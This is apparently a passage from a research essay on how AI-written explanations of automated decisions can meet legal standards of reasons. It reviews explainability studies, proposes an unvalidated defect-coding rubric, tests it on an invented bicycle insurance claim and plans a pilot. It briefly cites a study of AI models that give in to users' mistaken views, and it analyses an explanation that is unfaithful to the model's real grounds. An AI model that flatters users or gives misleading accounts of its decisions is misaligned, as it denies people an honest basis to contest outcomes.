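Under a 2011 judgment of Germany's Federal Supreme Court, a company director who relies on an outside expert must check whether the advice is plausible. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues write in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024) that this means checking the expert's report for wrong assumptions, missing information, and contradictions or errors that a layperson could recognise. They think a director who relies on an AI model should be able to check its output in the same way.

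This check is close to the courts' lists of defects, but Fresz and colleagues did not develop it into a list. They worked out which general properties explanation methods need under the law on directors' duties, data protection, and product safety and liability. They took twelve of these properties from a review of 361 computer science papers, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022). The last column shows which of the twelve Fresz and colleagues consider necessary for someone who wants to understand an automated decision and object to it.

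| Property | What it describes | Legally necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | How faithful the explanation is to the model | Yes |
| Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour it covers | Yes |
| Consistency | Whether identical inputs get identical explanations | Yes |
| Continuity | Whether similar inputs get similar explanations | No |
| Contrastivity | Whether it shows why this outcome occurred and not another | Yes |
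| Covariate complexity | How complicated its factors and their interactions are | Yes |
| Compactness | How long it is | Yes |
| Composition | Its format and organisation | No |
| Confidence | Whether it states how certain the model or the explanation is | Yes |
| Context | How well it suits the reader's needs | Yes |
| Coherence | How well it agrees with what people already know or believe | No |
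| Controllability | Whether the reader can interact with it | Yes |

"Correctness" here means faithfulness. Ecuador's court uses "correct" differently, to distinguish a legally correct justification from a sufficient one. Fresz and colleagues consider faithfulness necessary in all three areas of law and conclude that most current explanation methods cannot guarantee it. They suggest comparing several methods instead, but acknowledge that the methods can agree and still be wrong.

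The twelve properties almost entirely leave out two of the legal defects, merely apparent reasons and contradictory reasons. A circular explanation is close to the first defect, and courts annul decisions for merely apparent reasons. But Nauta and colleagues treat circularity as a fault of presentation, under composition, and Fresz and colleagues find no legal requirement about composition. Contradictory reasons are missing because Nauta and colleagues limit coherence to agreement with outside knowledge and exclude whether the parts of an explanation are consistent with each other.

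Researchers have also tended to measure the properties that matter least in law. Of the 312 papers in the review that introduced an explanation method, 33 percent supported it only with examples that looked reasonable. The papers that reported measurements usually covered one or two properties, and coherence was among the most common.

*How should an explanation be?* (Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé, 2025) matches five technical goals with five legal ones. The technical goals are low complexity, fidelity to the model, accuracy on new cases, robustness (similar cases get similar explanations) and homogeneity (explanations are equally faithful across groups of people). The legal goals are giving the information the law requires, serving the law's purpose, truthfulness, intelligibility and accessibility.

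The legal and technical goals do not match one to one. Truthfulness depends on every technical goal except low complexity, which corresponds to intelligibility and often conflicts with the rest. Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues therefore propose a cycle in which designers use the law to choose an explanation method, adjust it to the technical and procedural goals, and then check the result against the law again. This is sensible advice for designing a system, but it gives a grader no rule for deciding whether one letter is adequate. They also consider the legal goals impossible to quantify, which is a reason for caution about any rubric that produces a numerical score.

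*What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, also treats contesting a decision as a purpose of explaining it, as do *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) and *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025).

### The closest published rubrics

Nobody appears to have published a rubric based on the courts' categories of defective reasons, at least in English or Spanish. Santano's categories come closest in content but don't include a severing test.

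The closest rubric in form comes from education. Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrik's Cube*, wrote a series of yes-or-no questions for grading explanations of multiple-choice answers:

1. Does the explanation state an action and a reason? If so, it is at least a "commentary".
2. Does it pass six tests, including grammar, conciseness and coherence? If it fails any of them, it is a bad commentary and grading stops.
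3. Does it give evidence? If so, it is a "justification", and the evaluator checks whether the evidence is plausible.
4. Does it also try to persuade? If so, it is an "argument", and the evaluator checks whether its position is clear.

Galvan-Sosa and colleagues' rubric asks simple questions in a fixed order, which is a good model for a legal rubric, but some of the questions would need to change. A wordy explanation fails at the second step, so the evaluator never considers its evidence, and lack of conciseness was by far the main reason evaluators marked AI models' commentaries as bad. Peru's tribunal, however, does not treat superfluous reasons as a defect. The researchers also left out faithfulness because it concerns models' internal workings, and they wanted a rubric for any explanation.

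The two human evaluators scored 0.86 on their own measure of agreement for the type of explanation and 0.88 for its parts and qualities. GPT-4o, the third evaluator, scored almost as well on that measure but only 0.48 on another, which the researchers designed because AI models' preference for the label "justification" could inflate agreement.

The codebook in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) instead uses scales from 1 to 5 to rate people's explanations of why online content is illegal. The scales measure how many legal elements an explanation covers, how proportionate its reasoning is and how deep it goes. The proportionality item combines clarity, accuracy and legal proportionality in one score, so a 3 would not show a developer which of them to fix.

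Some of the legal categories also appear in work unrelated to law. For *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a language model sorted faults in the reasoning of three AI models into groups, adding a new group only when a fault fit no existing one. Two of the groups, circular verification and answers asserted without derivation, resemble merely apparent reasons, which suggests that this category describes a real kind of failure rather than just a legal convention.

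### True reasons that are not enough

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) offers a metric for insufficient reasons that is closer to the law than the technical measure of sufficiency. In one example, a family applying for public housing in the United States has assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a suitable home, and either fact bars it from admission. The language model Gemma-4-12B gave only the assets as the reason for the refusal. That reason was true, but if the family brought its assets under the limit and reapplied, the housing authority would refuse it because of the home.

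An explanation has "recourse validity" if changing the facts it cites could reverse the decision without changing what the person asked for. If several independent reasons each justify the refusal, the explanation must cite at least one changeable fact from each. In tests on 20 models, 37 percent of the explanations that fully stated a true reason cited facts that the person could not have changed to reverse the refusal.

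The wording of a grader's question made a large difference. Three AI judges saw the rules, the case and an explanation. When asked whether the stated reasons were true, they rated 84 to 89 percent of explanations 4 or 5 out of 5. These ratings barely separated explanations that offered a way to reverse the decision from those that did not (0.56 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). When the judges were asked whether changing the facts named in the explanation would get the request approved, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B scored only 0.67. A rubric should therefore ask what a person could do with the reasons, and its designers should test each AI grader before trusting it.

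Recourse differs from legal sufficiency. The reasons for a refusal based on citizenship can be sufficient even if there is nothing the applicant can change. A letter that mentioned only "net assets", without the family's figure or the limit, could help to satisfy the metric but leave the family unable to check the decision.

The next table sets each legal defect beside the nearest metric.

| Legal defect | Question for the grader | Nearest metric | What the metric misses |
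|---|---|---|---|
| Absent reasons | Does the text offer any reason? | Length | A long letter may contain no reason |
| Merely apparent reasons | What ground does the text add to the decision? | RORA | Words can help predict a decision without justifying it |
| Insufficient reasons | Could the person check and contest the decision, given the stakes? | Recourse validity | Missing figures and limits, and the level of the stakes |
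| Contradictory reasons, within the text | Do any statements conflict? | ROSCOE's self-consistency score | Conflicts among three or more statements, and whether the rest is enough |
| Contradictory reasons, against the decision | Does the text's conclusion match the output? | TrAC's check of the final answer | A conclusion that a reader takes differently from the model |
| Irrelevant reasons | Is the text about the point being decided? | ROSCOE's alignment score | Off-point text that repeats the right vocabulary |
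| Incongruent reasons | Does the text answer the person's relevant arguments? | Contrastivity tests | The particular argument, since they only compare explanations of different outcomes |
| Incomprehensible reasons | Could the recipient follow it? | Number of conditions in a rule | Short sentences that are unclear |

The metrics are most useful for defects that a program can find by comparing sentences. They are least useful for incongruence and insufficiency, which a grader can judge only by knowing what the person argued and what she stands to lose.

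### An illustrative rubric

The rubric below is an illustration that nobody has validated. Before grading starts, someone has to decide whether the person is owed an explanation and list what an explanation of this kind of decision must include. The list usually includes at least the fact that led to the decision and the rule or limit that makes that fact matter. A more serious decision needs a longer list. The grader sees the explanation, the output and everything the person submitted, but isn't told whether the output was right.

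| Step | What the grader does | Defect code | Does the text fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is there a reason? | Writes down one ground that the text adds to the decision | Absent, or merely apparent if the text only restates the decision or uses general phrases | Yes, and grading stops |
| 2. Is it intelligible? | Marks passages the recipient could not reasonably follow | Incomprehensible | Depends on step 5 |
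| 3. Does it match the output? | Quotes the text's conclusion and compares it with the decision | Contradictory | Yes |
| 4. Does it answer the question? | Quotes the answer to each relevant argument, and marks passages about something else | Incongruent if an answer is missing; irrelevant if a passage is off the point | Yes if incongruent; otherwise depends on step 5 |
| 5. Is the rest enough for the stakes? | Marks conflicting statements, sets aside all marked passages and quotes the words that state each required element | Contradictory for the conflicting statements; insufficient if an element was never there | Yes if any element is missing |

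The last step is Ecuador's severing test. If an element is missing only because the grader set aside a passage, she records the passage's fault instead of "insufficient", because the developer has to repair that fault. If the text is adequate without the passage, she records the fault but passes the text.

Each entry consists of a code and the passage it refers to, and the rubric has no total score. A text may have several codes. Annotators in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), a study of AI models that give in to users' mistaken views, had to choose one category per text, using the first logical breach if there were several. That makes agreement easier to calculate but loses information about later faults.

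Graders also need a rule for how charitably to read a letter. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), legal experts judged the sufficiency of passages that a model had selected from human rights cases. By default, they had to take the passages at face value, but they could look up what a pronoun referred to or how the text defined a term. The same rule works well for letters. The grader may use a definition given elsewhere in the same letter, but not her own knowledge of how insurers or banks operate.

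The rubric has no separate codes for Peru's headings on invalid inferences and unjustified premises. In both cases the text fails to support something it needs, so the grader records "insufficient" and quotes the passage. This is less precise than the Peruvian list, but graders don't have to agree on whether the fault is a bad inference or an unjustified premise.

### Six explanations of one insurance claim

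An invented claim shows how the steps work. A cyclist's insurance cover rose from €800 to €2,400 on 1 March, and her bicycle was stolen on 12 March. The insurer's AI model flagged her claim, and the insurer paused payment to investigate. She had enclosed an email from 20 January requesting the higher cover, as evidence that she had not arranged it just before the theft.

The insurer's policy is to investigate any theft within 30 days of an increase in cover. Because it has delayed payment, not refused it, it must state the fact that led to the flag and the 30-day limit that makes that fact relevant. To refuse payment for fraud, it would also have to give evidence of dishonesty and explain why her email did not remove the suspicion.

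The insurer could send any of these explanations:

1. "We have put payment on hold because the theft took place 11 days after your higher cover began, and we investigate any theft within 30 days of an increase. We have your email of 20 January, but we count from 1 March, when the new cover began, because you could not have claimed the higher amount before then."
2. "We have put payment on hold because our system selected your claim for further investigation."
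3. "We have put payment on hold because of the timing of the theft. We have your email of 20 January, but we count from 1 March, when the new cover began, because you could not have claimed the higher amount before then."
4. "We investigate any theft within 30 days of an increase in cover. You asked for the increase on 20 January, and we count from that date, so the theft took place after 51 days. Your claim needs no investigation. We have put payment on hold for an investigation."
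5. "We have put payment on hold because the theft took place 11 days after your cover increased, and we investigate any theft within 30 days of an increase. We have read your email of 20 January carefully."
6. "We have put payment on hold because your receipt does not show the bicycle's frame number, and we investigate any claim above €2,000 without one. We have your email of 20 January, but the date of the increase plays no part in this check."

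| Explanation | Code | Passage the grader records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | "11 days after your higher cover began" and "within 30 days" |
| 2 | Merely apparent | "our system selected your claim" |
| 3 | Insufficient | "the timing of the theft", with no words that state the limit |
| 4 | Contradictory | "needs no investigation" and "on hold for an investigation" |
| 5 | Incongruent | "We have read your email of 20 January carefully" |
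| 6 | None | "does not show the bicycle's frame number" and "above €2,000 without one" |

The explanation that cites "the timing of the theft" answers her argument about the email. But she cannot tell how long after 1 March the theft had to happen to avoid an investigation, so she cannot check whether the insurer applied its own limit. The commentary on US credit law would allow a lender to name a factor this briefly. If the insurer followed that standard, it would drop the limit from the list of required elements, and the explanation would pass.

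If the letter about the 11 days and the email also had a paragraph about the cyclist's car insurance, the grader would mark that paragraph as irrelevant and pass the rest. She could not pass the letter that says no investigation is needed in the same way, because its reasons support paying the claim, and removing them would leave a decision without reasons.

Graders could reasonably disagree about the letter that only assures the cyclist that the insurer has read her email. One might mark it as incongruent because it mentions her argument but never answers it. Another might argue that "11 days after your cover increased" is an implicit answer, since it shows that the insurer counts from the day the cover took effect. Ecuador's court accepted an implicit answer in the Agnamar case. The first grader has the better argument, because the cyclist disputes the starting date and the letter only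 repeats the insurer's date. A stricter rule requiring an answer to include why the argument fails would settle this case. But it would also fail letters in which the answer is obvious, so it is better to record both views and the words each grader relied on.

### Testing faithfulness by rerunning the claim

The letter about the frame number has no legal defect, and a grader who has only the text should pass it. To find out whether the letter is true, the insurer has to change the claim and run the model again. The scores below are invented, and the model flags any claim that scores above 0.50.

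| Start of higher cover | Frame number on receipt | Score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days before the theft | No | 0.84 | Yes |
| 11 days before the theft | Yes | 0.83 | Yes |
| 40 days before the theft | No | 0.22 | No |
| 40 days before the theft | Yes | 0.21 | No |

Adding the frame number makes almost no difference, while starting the higher cover earlier clears the claim. The letter is unfaithful because it cites the frame number, which hardly mattered, and denies that the timing of the higher cover had any influence. If the cyclist spent a week getting the frame number from the shop, the model would still flag her claim. The explanation based on the 11 days passes this test. Runs at 29 and 31 days would show whether the model applies the 30-day limit.

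The tester needs all four combinations because two reasons can each be enough to trigger the flag. Removing only one then leaves the flag in place, so neither seems to matter, as with the loan applicant's debt and short time in her job. An explanation that cited only one of the two would be insufficient, like the housing refusal that mentioned only the assets. The insurer should name both reasons, or at least tell the cyclist that there is another.

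This result belongs in a separate record from the defect codes. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that an AI-written explanation should reflect the actual reasons for a decision, not a later justification designed to discourage appeals. It adds that this requirement is hard to enforce against human officials, but an insurer can rerun its model.

To do so months later, the insurer must have kept the version of the model and the data it used. If the insurer has retrained its model since March, a new run shows how the current model would treat the claim, which may not be how the old one treated it. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), which proposes what organisations should preserve about their decisions, relies on the same principle as *Chenery*, that only the reasons used at the time count. Fresz and colleagues also recommend storing explanations in a permanent form.

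### The objection that this is another checklist

Ecuador's court abandoned its own test partly because judges followed it like an algorithm. This rubric has five steps in a fixed order, so it could go wrong in the same way. A grader could work through the steps, find no defect and conclude that the letter must be adequate.

The rubric reduces this risk by having no total score and by requiring the grader to quote the words behind each finding, so another person can disagree about a particular passage. It should also include the label "other" for a fault that none of the codes covers, and "borderline" for a text that careful readers could judge either way. These labels make such cases visible but do not resolve them.

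Even with these features, an insurer could count the codes and advertise that 96 percent of its letters are free of defects. That figure would recreate the false exactness the court objected to, especially if another team of graders would have reached 85 percent. A count can still help a developer see whether a new model produces more incongruent letters than the old one, provided that the same graders read both sets under the same rules and the developer reports how often they disagreed. Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues would probably object to any such count because they hold that legal goals can only be judged in context, but that position is a little too strict.

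The grader, unlike a judge, has no complaint to work from, so the lack of codes on a letter should never count against a person who later objects to the letter. Her objection may identify an unanswered argument that the grader did not recognise as relevant. The insurer should then have someone reread the letter with that argument in mind.

### How a pilot could validate the rubric

A pilot would need to test whether graders can apply the codes consistently and whether the codes measure anything useful. It could start with 400 short explanations of insurance and credit decisions. Lawyers would write 120 sound explanations and 40 with each of the rubric's seven defects, counting the two kinds of contradiction as one defect. Half of each group would accompany a wrong decision. Another 100 explanations would come unaltered from current AI models, because planted defects may be easier to notice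 than natural ones.

Three lawyers and three people without legal training would grade every text independently, without knowing which ones contained a planted defect. After grading half of the texts, they would discuss their disagreements and revise the rules, then grade the other half under the revised rules. The researchers would report agreement for each code, and separately for texts that at least one grader marked as defective. They would merge any codes that graders could not tell apart.

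Forty examples of each defect would allow only rough estimates. If graders found 80 percent of the incongruent texts, the standard error would be about 6 percentage points, or about 9 with just the 20 examples in the second half. The pilot could therefore show that a code works badly, but it could not rank codes with similar results.

Good agreement would not be enough, so the pilot would also need tests of validity:

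- Padding: adding polite but empty paragraphs to a text should not change its codes.
- Accuracy: graders should find the same defects at the same rate whether the decision was right or wrong.
- Use: new participants would read an explanation and write an objection to the decision. Lawyers who had not seen the codes would then judge whether the objection addressed a ground the decision depended on.
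- Faithfulness: researchers would build a simple model with a known rule, write true and false explanations of its decisions, and check whether rerunning altered cases tells them apart. Nauta and colleagues describe this kind of check with a transparent model as one way to measure correctness.

The test of use matters most, because the legal duty to give reasons exists so that people can contest decisions. If participants wrote equally good objections after reading texts that passed and texts that failed, the rubric would not be measuring sufficiency, even if the graders agreed on the scores.

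The pilot should also test a much simpler rubric, in which a separate group of graders answers one question about the same texts: "Could this person tell what to challenge?" The answers might predict the quality of people's objections as well as the five steps do. If so, an insurer that only wanted to find inadequate letters could use the question alone, and the codes would be worth the extra work only if they helped developers correct the faults.
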